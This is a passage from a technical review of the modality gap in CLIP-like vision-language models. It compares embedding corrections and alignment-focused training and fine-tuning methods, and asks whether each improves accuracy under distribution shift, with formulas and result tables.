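The models within each group also differed in size. A wider gap went with better results in the group trained on DataComp-1B, but some developers in that group had used both larger networks and shortened captions. The short captions may have widened the gap while the larger networks raised accuracy.

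### Removing the dimensions that carry the gap

Schrodi and colleagues also found that a few of the several hundred dimensions in each embedding account for most of the gap, and that two are enough to separate all the images from all the texts. They set these dimensions to zero one after another, starting with the one whose mean differed most between images and texts, and rescaled the embeddings each time. The gap gradually closed, but performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered.

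They illustrate the problem with an image at (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its true caption at (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption at (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45):

| Numbers kept | Cosine with the true caption | Cosine with the wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Last three | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| Last two | 0.994 | 0.986 |

The first number adds 8 × 5 = 40 to both dot products, so deleting it does not change the difference between them. The answer flips because the cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, and deleting the first number shortens the true caption's vector far more than the wrong one's.

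In a further test, they shifted averaged embeddings. For example, one can represent "green" by averaging the embeddings of texts that combine the word with many different objects, or by averaging the embeddings of images of green objects. For CLIP on MIT-States, a collection of objects in different conditions, the shift raised alignment, measured as the average cosine between the text and image averages, from 0.39 to 0.86. Accuracy barely changed, going from 46.87% to 46.84% on objects and from 19.74% to 19.70% on adjectives.

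Schrodi and colleagues suggest that shifting embeddings to close the gap fails because images and texts have different neighbours. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once using average image embeddings and once using text embeddings, and measured how much the two rankings disagreed. A score of 0 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings would average 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 on the other four datasets, and SigLIP scored about 0.50 on all five. Adding the same vector to every text embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it cannot correct these disagreements.

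### How a plain shift favours some classes

Different neighbourhoods could explain why a shift fails to help, but not why it does harm. A short calculation in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* accounts for much of the harm. Let t꜀ be the text embedding for class c. After the shift, and before rescaling, the score of that class for image x is

(x − λΔ)·(t꜀ + λΔ) = x·t꜀ + λ x·Δ − λ Δ·t꜀ − λ²‖Δ‖²

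For any one image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class, so they cannot change the ranking. The third term, −λΔ·t꜀, differs between classes but not between images, so it adds a fixed amount to each class's score.

Suppose the true class scores 0.01 higher than a rival class, but the rival's text has a more negative inner product with the gap vector. The table shows the effect of a shift of strength 0.5, omitting the terms that both classes share.

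| | True class | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the shift | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Inner product of text and gap vector | −0.30 | −0.36 |
| Bonus at λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Score after the shift | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Score after rescaling the texts | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The label changes even though both texts have moved closer to the image. Before rescaling, the rival text scores higher than the other once λ exceeds 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17, when only a third of the gap has closed.

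Rescaling the shifted texts makes the problem worse. The squared length of a shifted text is 1 + 2λΔ·t꜀ + λ²‖Δ‖², so the texts with the largest bonus also become the shortest. With a gap of 0.82, the true class's text shrinks to a length of 0.93 and the rival's to 0.90. Dividing by these lengths nearly doubles the rival's lead. Rescaling the image doesn't change the ranking, because it divides every class's score by the same number.

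Since Δ is the mean image x̄ minus the mean text t̄, the bonus equals λ(t̄·t꜀ − x̄·t꜀). It is largest for classes whose texts are close to the average text and far from the average image.

### Testing the explanation on ten datasets

*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* applied 21 shifts to CLIP on ten classification datasets, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT. Small shifts that narrowed the gap raised accuracy slightly, but larger ones lowered it. At λ = 0.5, accuracy averaged 15.1 points below the original.

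At the worst settings, the shift made 33,804 correct predictions wrong and corrected only 5,238 wrong ones. On average, five classes in each dataset received 67% of the newly wrong predictions. The paper calls this concentration prediction-level hubness.

If the bonus is responsible, classes with a larger bonus should receive more of the extra predictions. The table gives the rank correlation between the bonus and each of three counts at λ = 0.5.

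| Count for each class | Average correlation | Range over ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Images assigned to the class | 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.89 |
| Increase since before the shift | 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Correct predictions redirected to the class | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.84 |

Subtracting the bonus from each class's score after the shift made predictions less concentrated and, on most datasets, partly restored accuracy. This is evidence that the bonus is the cause, which the correlations alone do not show.

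Some recovery was certain, however. Without rescaling, subtracting the bonus would restore the original ranking exactly, because only terms common to all classes would remain. The test is more useful for showing that the bonus causes only part of the damage, so rescaling must cause the rest.

Accuracy also tends to fall as predictions become more concentrated, but this finding is only correlational. Across the plain shifts, the rank correlation between accuracy and concentration averaged −0.92 and was negative on all ten datasets. For CLIP-Refine, which narrows the gap by further training, it averaged about −0.5 and was negative on nine. No formula predicts which classes CLIP-Refine will favour, so concentration may accompany its errors without causing them.

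Plain shifts also reduce accuracy in larger models and with longer prompts. A larger CLIP model lost 10.5 points on average at λ = 0.5, and 22 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, accuracy still fell when detailed descriptions of each class replaced the usual template. A scoring rule that penalises texts lying close to many images halved the average loss in the smaller model, to 7.4 points. These results are all for classification, and closing the gap could still help in search.

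### Why other corrections leave accuracy alone

The projected correction from Chowers and colleagues leaves accuracy unchanged because it adds the same amount to every class's score. In the example above, both inner products become −0.33 after the projection, so both scores rise by 0.165. The scores are then 0.425 and 0.415, and the true class keeps its lead of 0.01. Rescaling no longer affects accuracy either, since every shifted text embedding has the same length.

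They found that the gap vector is nearly at right angles to the centred embeddings, but a plain shift can still change the predicted class because the margins between classes are so small. Suppose the gap vector has a cosine of 0.05 with one centred class text and 0 with another. The gap vector is 0.82 long and a centred CLIP text is about 0.7 long, so the two inner products differ by 0.82 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.029. Half of that is more than the true class's lead of 0.01.

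In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) closed the gap with a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from six models, including CLIP and SigLIP. These networks break each embedding into a few directions from a large dictionary, and the training encouraged them to use the same directions for matching images and texts. Some of the learned directions were active for both images and texts, and others for only one of the two.

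The shared directions carried all the information that matches images with texts, while the one-sided directions accounted for the gap. Removing them closed the gap without harming performance. Deleting whole dimensions may do so much damage because, according to Dhimoïla and colleagues, the dimensions that Schrodi and colleagues deleted also contain shared information.

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also object to shifts because they rearrange the embeddings arbitrarily. They prove that matching image and text embeddings cannot all coincide if images and texts occupy different subspaces. They propose rotating one subspace onto the other or projecting both onto the directions they share. They prove that these methods align matching embeddings perfectly, but the proof assumes that training has reached its optimum, which real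 models do not reach.

Simply centring the embeddings can help or hurt. Centring subtracts the mean image from every image and the mean text from every text, so it closes nearly all of the gap. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, it changed accuracy by anything from −4.2 points on Flowers102 to +4.1 on EuroSAT. The algebra suggests a reason:

(x − x̄)·(t꜀ − t̄) = x·t꜀ − x̄·t꜀ + terms common to all classes

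Centring subtracts each class's average score over the dataset. This helps when a text scores highly on every image regardless of what the image shows, but it can hurt when a class is more common than the others. Flowers102 has unusually uneven class sizes, which may partly explain the result there. The effect of centring also depends on the prompt template. With "a photo of a" in place of "a satellite photo of", centring raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 15.3 points.

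### What the size of the gap can tell

If a correction nearly removes the gap without changing a model's accuracy, the gap's size did not limit that accuracy. The gap's size is not a reliable way to choose between models either, since it also varies with their training data and temperature.

The size of the gap matters more for searches over collections that mix images and texts. The average cosine similarity is 0.51 between two texts but 0.22 between an image and its caption, so a written query will tend to return unrelated texts ahead of the photograph it describes. Closing the gap could improve such a search even if it left classification unchanged.

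None of these studies tested whether correcting a finished model helps under natural distribution shift. Liang and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues and *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* all used standard datasets. EuroSAT's satellite images differ from most photographs on the web, but EuroSAT has no matching standard test, which is needed to calculate effective robustness. Eslami and de Melo measured accuracy under natural shift, but for retrained models, whose encoders had changed along with the gap.

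A direct test could estimate one model's gap vector on ImageNet and measure the model's accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet at several strengths of correction, then repeat the measurements with a gap vector estimated from each shifted dataset. Sketches have a different mean embedding from photographs, so a plain shift based on them would favour different classes. Plain shifts, centring and the removal of one-sided directions all need this test, but the exact projected correction does not because it changes no predictions.

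## Does training for closer alignment help under distribution shift?

Unlike an exact projected correction, training can change which text is nearest to an image, so it could improve accuracy on sketches and unfamiliar photographs. Several methods that train for closer alignment raise accuracy under shift, mostly by one to three percentage points. Higher accuracy on ImageNet predicts most of that gain, and the gains do not grow with the alignment score.

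### AlignCLIP

Eslami and de Melo suspected that images and texts end up far apart partly because CLIP's two encoders share no weights. In AlignCLIP, images and texts have separate first layers, which turn patches of pixels or pieces of words into vectors, but then pass through the same 12-layer transformer and final projection. SharedCLIP is the version in which this weight sharing is the only change to CLIP.

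AlignCLIP also adds an intra-modality separation loss. With xᵢ for an image embedding and yᵢ for the embedding of its caption, the loss is

L(sep) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(Dᵢⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ/τ) ] )

In this softmax, the true caption competes with other images instead of other captions. Adding a constant to every image-text cosine doesn't change CLIP's own loss, but here it raises only the true pair's score, so closing the gap lowers the loss. This loss is high for an ordinary CLIP model, whose images are more similar to one another than to their captions (average cosines of 0.47 and 0.22). It falls only if captions move closer to their images or the images spread apart.

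The factor Dᵢⱼ stops the loss from separating images that belong together. It equals 1 minus the similarity of the two images' captions, measured by a separate, pretrained sentence encoder. If two captions have a similarity of 0.7, then D is 0.3, and an image-image cosine of 0.47 counts as 0.14. If the captions are unrelated, with a similarity of 0.05, the same cosine counts as 0.45, which is still higher than the true caption's score.

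Eslami and de Melo trained ordinary CLIP, SharedCLIP and AlignCLIP from scratch on the 12 million image-text pairs in CC12M. The 2024 and 2025 versions of their paper give the same alignment scores and ImageNet accuracies, and the results under shift below come from the 2024 version. The last column estimates what AlignCLIP would score under shift if its accuracy there had only kept pace with its ImageNet accuracy, assuming that both rise equally on the logit scale.

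| | CLIP | SharedCLIP | AlignCLIP | Expected for AlignCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score on ImageNet | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.63 | |
| ImageNet | 31.4% | 32.1% | 32.8% | |
| ImageNetV2 | 27.1% | 27.5% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8% | 40.2% | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.4% | 20.6% | 20.7% | 20.4% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose, from 6.5% to 7.0%, but results on that set do not follow a straight line. On the other three sets, the possible gains in effective robustness are 0.7, −0.1 and 0.3 points. If the line were flatter, with the slope of about 0.85 that the DataComp figures imply, they would be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 points. Differences this small can easily be noise. The gain on ImageNetV2 beyond the expected score is about 70 of its 10,000 photographs, and Eslami and de Melo give one figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs. On Flowers102, AlignCLIP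 scores 18.8% in both the 2024 and 2025 versions, but ordinary CLIP goes from 18.0% in the first to 19.9% in the second, which reverses their ranking.

The caption-based rescaling seems to help more on shifted photographs than on standard ones. Removing it left ImageNet accuracy at 32.8% but lowered ImageNetV2 accuracy from 29.1% to 27.9%, slightly below the expected 28.4%. The sentence encoder was trained on text outside CC12M, so some of the improvement may come from that extra text rather than from closer alignment.

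The separation loss also works without a shared transformer. Eslami and de Melo added it to a model with two ordinary encoders, which raised the alignment score to 0.59 and ImageNet accuracy to 32.0%. Accuracy stayed at 61.6% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 11.7% to 9.3% on a dataset of car models.

### CyCLIP and its two variants

Goel, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *CyCLIP*, started from a different symptom. Besides using zero-shot classification, one can label an image by finding the nearest image in a labelled collection. For a CLIP model that they trained on Conceptual Captions, the two methods agreed on only 16% of ImageNet's test images. CyCLIP adds two penalties to the contrastive loss:

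cross-modal: (1/N) Σⱼ Σₖ (xⱼ·yₖ − xₖ·yⱼ)²

in-modal: (1/N) Σⱼ Σₖ (xⱼ·xₖ − yⱼ·yₖ)²

The cross-modal penalty penalizes any difference between two similarities, such as that of a dog photograph to a cat's caption and that of the cat's photograph to the dog's caption. The in-modal penalty penalizes any difference between how similar two photographs are and how similar their captions are. Neither penalty includes the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption, because both differences are zero when a pair is compared with itself (j = k).

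All the models had a ResNet-50 image encoder and learned from 2.6 million pairs. Goel and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the penalties:

| Model | Alignment score | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.39 | 20.0% | 16.9% | 24.3% | 10.4% |
| CyCLIP, both penalties | 0.38 | 22.1% | 19.2% | 26.8% | 12.3% |
| In-modal penalty only | 0.61 | 21.2% | 18.4% | 24.6% | 10.9% |
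| Cross-modal penalty only | 0.07 | 21.7% | 18.7% | 28.0% | 12.8% |

CyCLIP therefore improves accuracy under shift without raising the alignment score. The single-penalty versions fit even less well with the view that closer alignment helps. The version whose image and caption embeddings are almost at right angles does best on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The version with the highest alignment score does worst of the three on every shifted set.

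The contrast remains after correcting for ImageNet accuracy with the same calculation as for AlignCLIP. The cross-modal version scores 1.7 points above its expected accuracy on ImageNet-R and 1.4 above on Sketch, while the in-modal version scores 1.1 and 0.2 points below. On ImageNetV2, all three versions score 0.2 to 0.5 points above their expected accuracy.

A second measurement by Goel and colleagues, which reflects the similarity between images and mismatched texts, helps explain why the alignment score is so uninformative. It implies an average cosine of roughly 0.55 for the in-modal version and 0.02 for the cross-modal one. True pairs have higher cosines than mismatched pairs by about 0.06 in the first version and 0.05 in the second. The in-modal penalty raised nearly all the image-text cosines together, which does not change the ranking.

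Goel and colleagues claim only that CyCLIP preserves CLIP's effective robustness. They checked this on ImageNetV2 with training sets of 500,000 to 4 million pairs, and CyCLIP was more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet at every size. The image features changed little, since linear classifiers fitted to them on 14 datasets averaged 58.0% accuracy for CLIP and 58.7% for CyCLIP. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better matching between images and class texts (semantic alignment), even though the cosine similarity between paired images and texts did not rise.

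### AspectCLIP

CyCLIP's in-modal penalty treats captions as full descriptions, but similar photographs can have unrelated captions. *AspectCLIP* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two photographs of aeroplanes, one with a caption describing an airliner's new paintwork and the other with the caption "digital art selected for the #". The penalty would push the two photographs apart because of what one caption leaves out, which is a case of information imbalance.

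AspectCLIP sorts the captions into four clusters before training, using a pretrained sentence encoder. The clusters roughly correspond to human activities, scenery, illustrations, and a mixture of objects and abstract ideas. Within a cluster, both of CyCLIP's penalties apply in full. Across clusters, AspectCLIP compares each pair only with the other cluster's average image x̄ₘ and average text ȳₘ:

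(xᵢ·ȳₘ − x̄ₘ·yᵢ)²  and  (xᵢ·x̄ₘ − yᵢ·ȳₘ)²

Averaging smooths out the details of individual captions. But four clusters are a coarse division, and two captions about human activities can still describe quite different things.

Yao and colleagues retrained CLIP and CyCLIP on Conceptual Captions to compare them with AspectCLIP. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP scored 9.8%, CyCLIP 11.7% and AspectCLIP 12.1%. The improvement was larger on ImageNetV2, where CLIP scored 18.1%, CyCLIP 21.1% and AspectCLIP 24.2%.

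AspectCLIP's ImageNetV2 result needs replication. Its top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the model's five best guesses) rises from 41.7% on ImageNet to 45.4% on ImageNetV2, the shifted set. CLIP and CyCLIP both score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and nothing in AspectCLIP's method explains why accuracy would rise under shift.

Yao and colleagues measure alignment by how often the nearest text and the nearest labelled image belong to the same class, not by cosine similarity. On ImageNet, this agreement rose from 16.3% for CLIP to 19.2% for CyCLIP and 19.4% for AspectCLIP. The 0.2-point difference between CyCLIP and AspectCLIP is too small to account for a 3-point gain on ImageNetV2.

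### CLIP-Refine

*Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLIP-Refine, which further trains an already trained model to avoid the expense of training a large one from scratch. The method combines two losses and makes a single pass through 118,000 captioned MS COCO images on one GPU.

The first, random feature alignment, draws a random vector z for each pair and pulls both embeddings towards it:

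L(random) = ½ ( ‖x − z‖² + ‖y − z‖² )

The shared target is meant to give image and text embeddings the same overall distribution without forcing each image to the same point as its caption. Randomness explains only part of the effect. With every z set to zero, the loss only penalises the length of the embeddings, but it still produced about 70% of the full loss's improvement in alignment and 40% of its improvement in accuracy.

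The second loss limits forgetting. A frozen copy of the original model supplies a probability for each caption, and CLIP-Refine averages these probabilities with the correct answer to get its training targets. If the original model gives the true caption a probability of 0.6 and a rival 0.3, the targets become 0.8 and 0.15.

On Flickr8K, a collection of captioned photographs, the average squared distance between partners fell from 1.372 to 1.285, equivalent to a rise in the alignment score from 0.31 to 0.36. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried a direct penalty on the distance between an image and its caption, ‖x − y‖², in place of the random targets:

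| | Original CLIP | CLIP-Refine | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score on Flickr8K | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet | 59.0% | 60.9% | 52.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 51.8% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 64.8% | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.4% | 41.5% | 34.7% |

CLIP-Refine's accuracy is 0.5 points higher than expected on ImageNet-R and 1.2 points higher on Sketch, but 0.3 points lower on ImageNetV2. The ImageNet figures here come from the main results because an appendix gives conflicting ones for some of the comparison models.

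The direct penalty raised alignment far more than CLIP-Refine did, but it lowered accuracy everywhere. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the drop to crowding. Pulling matching images and texts together also made the embeddings cover the sphere less evenly, while CLIP-Refine spread them out. Adachi and colleagues found similar crowding in the embeddings of corrupted images that CLIP misclassified.

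Effective robustness alone would be misleading about the direct penalty. The model trained with it lost accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and Sketch, but it gained 3.4 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and 2.3 on Sketch because accuracy there fell less than the ImageNet drop predicts. Closer alignment cannot be the reason for these gains, since extra training with CLIP's ordinary loss produced much the same pattern while lowering the alignment score to 0.29.

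*The Geometry of Compromise* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder trade-off. In its loss, as in AlignCLIP's, an image's true caption competes with other images. A corresponding term makes each caption's true image compete with other captions. Training starts with the ordinary contrastive loss and phases in the new terms. A weak setting narrowed the gap by 66.6% and lowered accuracy by 4.84%. A stronger setting narrowed it by 82.3% and raised a standard captioning score by 57%. Unlike classification, the captioning system needs image and text embeddings to be interchangeable, because it passes image embeddings to a decoder designed for text.

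### Are distances between images poorly learned?

AlignCLIP's separation loss and CyCLIP's in-modal penalty are both based on the assumption that ordinary CLIP places images poorly relative to one another. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) call this intra-modal misalignment in *Cross the Gap*. CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so two photographs could be equally similar to the word "cat" whether their embeddings are close together or far apart.

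Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that this argument considers only one text. Suppose the "cat" text lies at (1, 0) on a circle. An image with a cosine of 0.8 to it could be at (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6), and the cosine between those two positions is only 0.28. A second text at (0, 1) settles the matter, because its cosine is 0.6 with the first position and −0.6 with the second. In d dimensions, d linearly independent texts determine every image embedding:

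X = T⁻¹S

The rows of T are the text embeddings, the columns of X are the image embeddings, and S holds the cosines between them. The similarities between images then follow.

This refutes the claim that distances between images are arbitrary, but it does not show that they are good. The formula treats the image-text cosines as exact, but training stops adjusting them once the true caption scores far enough above the others. If the text embeddings lie in a narrow cone, small errors in S can also become large errors in X.

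The experiments are stronger evidence. Supporters of the hypothesis had cited CLIP's results on an easy collection of cats and dogs, where searching by text gave a mean average precision (a score for ranked results) of 99.3 and searching with an example image gave 87.1. Herzog and Wang repeated the image search with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, and got 81.8 and 84.3. These models were trained with an image-image loss and still scored lower than CLIP, so the lack of that loss cannot explain CLIP's weaker image search. Two photographs of cats can differ in many features that a general-purpose model captures, and an example image does not show which of them the user wants to match.

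They also compared SigLIP, which learns only from image-text pairs, with SigLIP 2, whose training adds an image-only objective. The two models had almost identical spreads of similarities within and between classes. A simple classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class, without text, averaged 82.5% over eleven datasets with SigLIP's features, 83.0% with SigLIP 2's and 78.2% with DINOv2's. The models learned from different data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss.

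Mistretta and colleagues improved image search by converting each query image into an artificial word and searching with its text embedding. For one CLIP model, this raised average precision over 13 datasets from 41.6 to 42.9. Herzog and Wang got 49.0 without any conversion, by keeping only the directions in which the embeddings of ImageNet's class names vary most. The same projection made results worse when the task was to match driving scenes by weather or time of day. It therefore seems to help by discarding details irrelevant to the main object, not by correcting the distances between embeddings.

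Herzog and Wang do not claim to have ruled out misalignment altogether. They object that AlignCLIP succeeds only with its shared encoder trained from scratch, although the version with separate encoders partly answers this objection. CyCLIP's results favour Herzog and Wang, because the version without any penalty on image-image distances did better on most shifted datasets than the version designed to correct those distances.

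### Comparing the methods

The table gives changes in percentage points relative to each paper's own CLIP model. CLIP-Refine's alignment scores come from Flickr8K and the other cosine scores from ImageNet. AspectCLIP's accuracy figures are top-5.

| Method | Training pairs | Alignment | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedCLIP | 12 million | 0.41 → 0.57 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
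| AlignCLIP | 12 million | 0.41 → 0.63 | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| CyCLIP | 2.6 million | 0.39 → 0.38 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| CyCLIP, in-modal only | 2.6 million | 0.39 → 0.61 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| CyCLIP, cross-modal only | 2.6 million | 0.39 → 0.07 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| AspectCLIP | About 3 million | Agreement 16.3% → 19.4% | +2.6 | +9.9 | +3.7 |
| CLIP-Refine | 118,000 after 400 million | 0.31 → 0.36 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +3.1 |
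| Direct penalty | 118,000 after 400 million | 0.31 → 0.63 | −6.5 | −6.4 | −3.7 |

Three of these models end with an alignment score above 0.6, but one gains moderately under shift, one gains little on sketches, and one loses several points. The score therefore predicts robustness poorly, even among models trained to change it.

Most of the models trained from scratch are also weak, reaching between 20% and 33% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. Their batches held 128 or 512 pairs instead of CLIP's 32,768, so each image was compared with far fewer mismatched captions. An extra loss may help in a small experiment by compensating for that shortage, but add little in a large one. Goel and colleagues name scale as the main limitation of their work. CLIP-Refine raised the average accuracy of larger models over twelve datasets by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but its tests under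 shift used only the smallest model.

None of the methods changes alignment alone. AlignCLIP adds a sentence encoder and removes one of the two transformers. CLIP-Refine adds new captioned images, and Yamaguchi and colleagues do not report how its second loss performs under shift without the random targets. Independent checks are also difficult. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* left AlignCLIP out of its controlled comparison because the only public version uses a different image encoder from the other models.

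The choice of training data can affect accuracy more than the alignment loss does. Across the twelve datasets, adding random targets to CLIP-Refine's second loss raised average accuracy from 53.1% to 54.7%. Running the complete method on CC12M instead of MS COCO lowered the average to 52.5%, below the original model's 52.7%. After Yamaguchi and colleagues removed poorly matched pairs from CC12M, leaving 4 million, the same method reached 60.1%.

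## Keeping or restoring alignment when a model is adapted

Most users start from a released model and adapt it, either by fine-tuning it on labelled images or by adjusting it to unlabelled images as they arrive. Ordinary fine-tuning raises accuracy on the new data but removes much of CLIP's robustness. Several methods recover part of that robustness, some by pulling image and text embeddings closer together.

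### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

The usual way to adapt a vision-language model is to turn the embeddings of the class texts into a linear classifier, then train either that classifier alone or the classifier and the image encoder together on labelled images. The text encoder is not used during this training. The classifier's weights drift away from the embeddings of the class texts, and nothing in the loss keeps image embeddings close to those of the texts that describe them.

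In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet. The averages in the last column also include ImageNet-A.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| Classifier fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
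| Whole model fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Old and new weights averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 76.9% |

As Radford and colleagues also found, retraining only the classifier removes much of the effective robustness. The image features don't change, so the loss must come from the class directions, which now fit ImageNet's photographs better than drawings. Training the encoder as well lowers accuracy under shift by another 4 points. Both results fit the view that training data determines robustness, because fine-tuning favors whatever separates the classes in ImageNet's images.

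Standard accuracy is a poor indicator of how much robustness a model loses when it is adapted. In one comparison, two learning rates led to ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

### Averaging the old and new weights

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Wortsman and colleagues proposed, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning). With θ₀ for the weights of the original model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new weights are

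θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The method needs no extra training and no extra computation in use.

When only the classifier has changed, averaging the original and fine-tuned models' weights is the same as averaging their scores. Suppose the original model scores a sketch of a lemon 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores it 3 and 4. The averages are 4 for "lemon" and 3 for "tennis ball", so the combined model answers "lemon", because the original model had the larger margin. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tends to have larger margins under distribution shift, while the fine-tuned model tends to have larger margins on ImageNet, so the combined model tends to follow whichever is more accurate on the data at hand.

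This explanation does not directly apply to a whole network, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts gives accuracy no better than guessing. Averaging apparently works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original model's weights and stayed close enough to them that accuracy remains high for every weighted average of the two.

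WiSE-FT recovers only part of the lost effective robustness. If accuracy everywhere had risen as much on the logit scale as it did on ImageNet, the averaged model would score about 76% on sketches and 82% on ObjectNet, rather than 64.7% and 71.1%. The method is still very useful in practice. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife cameras, it beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on standard data.

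### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Another remedy keeps the text encoder in use. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLYP, which pairs each labelled image with a text made from its class name and a randomly chosen template, such as "a photo of a small {class}". FLYP then trains both encoders on these pairs with CLIP's contrastive loss. The fine-tuned model still classifies an image by its nearest class text.

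Correcting for images of the same class within a batch lowered accuracy, even though a batch of 512 ImageNet images contains about 131 same-class pairs and the loss counts each image's text as a wrong match for the other image in the pair.

Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with other methods on seven shifted test sets, five of them built around ImageNet. On average, FLYP scored 4.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning under shift and 1.8 points higher on standard data. It beat the best earlier method, which trains the classifier first and then the whole model, by a little over 1 point on both. When they averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning for every method, FLYP had the highest shifted accuracy at any given ImageNet accuracy, so it adds some effective robustness relative to the other methods.

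A version that trained both encoders with cross-entropy did worse, even though it used the same templates and also compared images with class texts. Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with the pre-training loss matters in itself, beyond the continued matching of images with texts, but they call the reason poorly understood.

### Narrowing the gap during fine-tuning

FLYP's advantage probably does not come from a smaller modality gap. Oh, So and colleagues (2022), in *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning*, found that images and texts stay in two separate clusters even after fine-tuning with the contrastive loss. Their remedy makes the loss harder to satisfy. It mixes an image embedding x with its caption's embedding y at a random point on the arc between them:

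m(x, y) = x sin(λθ)/sin θ + y sin((1 − λ)θ)/sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. Following the arc keeps the mixture at length 1. An extra loss then compares each true pair with mixtures of other pairs, whereas CLIP's loss uses the other captions.

The average cosines from earlier sections show why this narrows the gap. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.22 with its own caption, 0.47 with another image and 0.15 with the other image's caption. Its cosine with the midpoint between the other image and its caption is 0.40, nearly twice the cosine with its own caption. The extra loss therefore pushes on the embeddings in a similar way to AlignCLIP's separation loss.

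Oh and colleagues report better retrieval, calibration and classification under shift. Their full method also mixes images with images and texts with texts, which can reduce overconfidence without changing the gap. They found that the distance between an image and its caption was not directly related to performance. They replaced it with a measure of semantic alignment rather than of the gap, namely how much closer an image is to its own caption than to the nearest wrong one.

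The 2025 method of Kim and Hwang, in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, rewards a smaller gap directly. For image i, the loss is

L = −xᵢ·yᵢ/τ + (1 − γ) log Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ)

When γ = 0, this is CLIP's image-to-text loss. When γ is positive, raising every cosine similarity by c lowers the loss by γc/τ. For example, with γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.01, raising every cosine similarity by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1.

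Kim and Hwang's detector identifies images that belong to none of the known classes. It compares an image's similarity to the class names with its similarity to a list of unrelated words, and flags the image if it is too similar to the unrelated words. Training pulls ImageNet's images towards ImageNet's class names but not towards the unrelated words, which makes the two similarities easier to tell apart. Kim and Hwang report state-of-the-art detection on ImageNet benchmarks, where their main comparisons include FLYP and multimodal mixup. They say the gap between image and text embeddings has minimal impact on ordinary classification, because choosing the most similar text is straightforward with or without it.

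### Adapting to test images without labels

Fine-tuning needs labelled images, which users often lack for the conditions a model will meet. Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled test images themselves. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), introduced in 2022, is the standard starting point. It freezes both encoders and replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few adjustable vectors. For each test image, it then does the following:

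1. It makes several dozen altered copies of the image, for example by cropping.
2. It computes the class probabilities for each copy and keeps only the copies with the most confident predictions.
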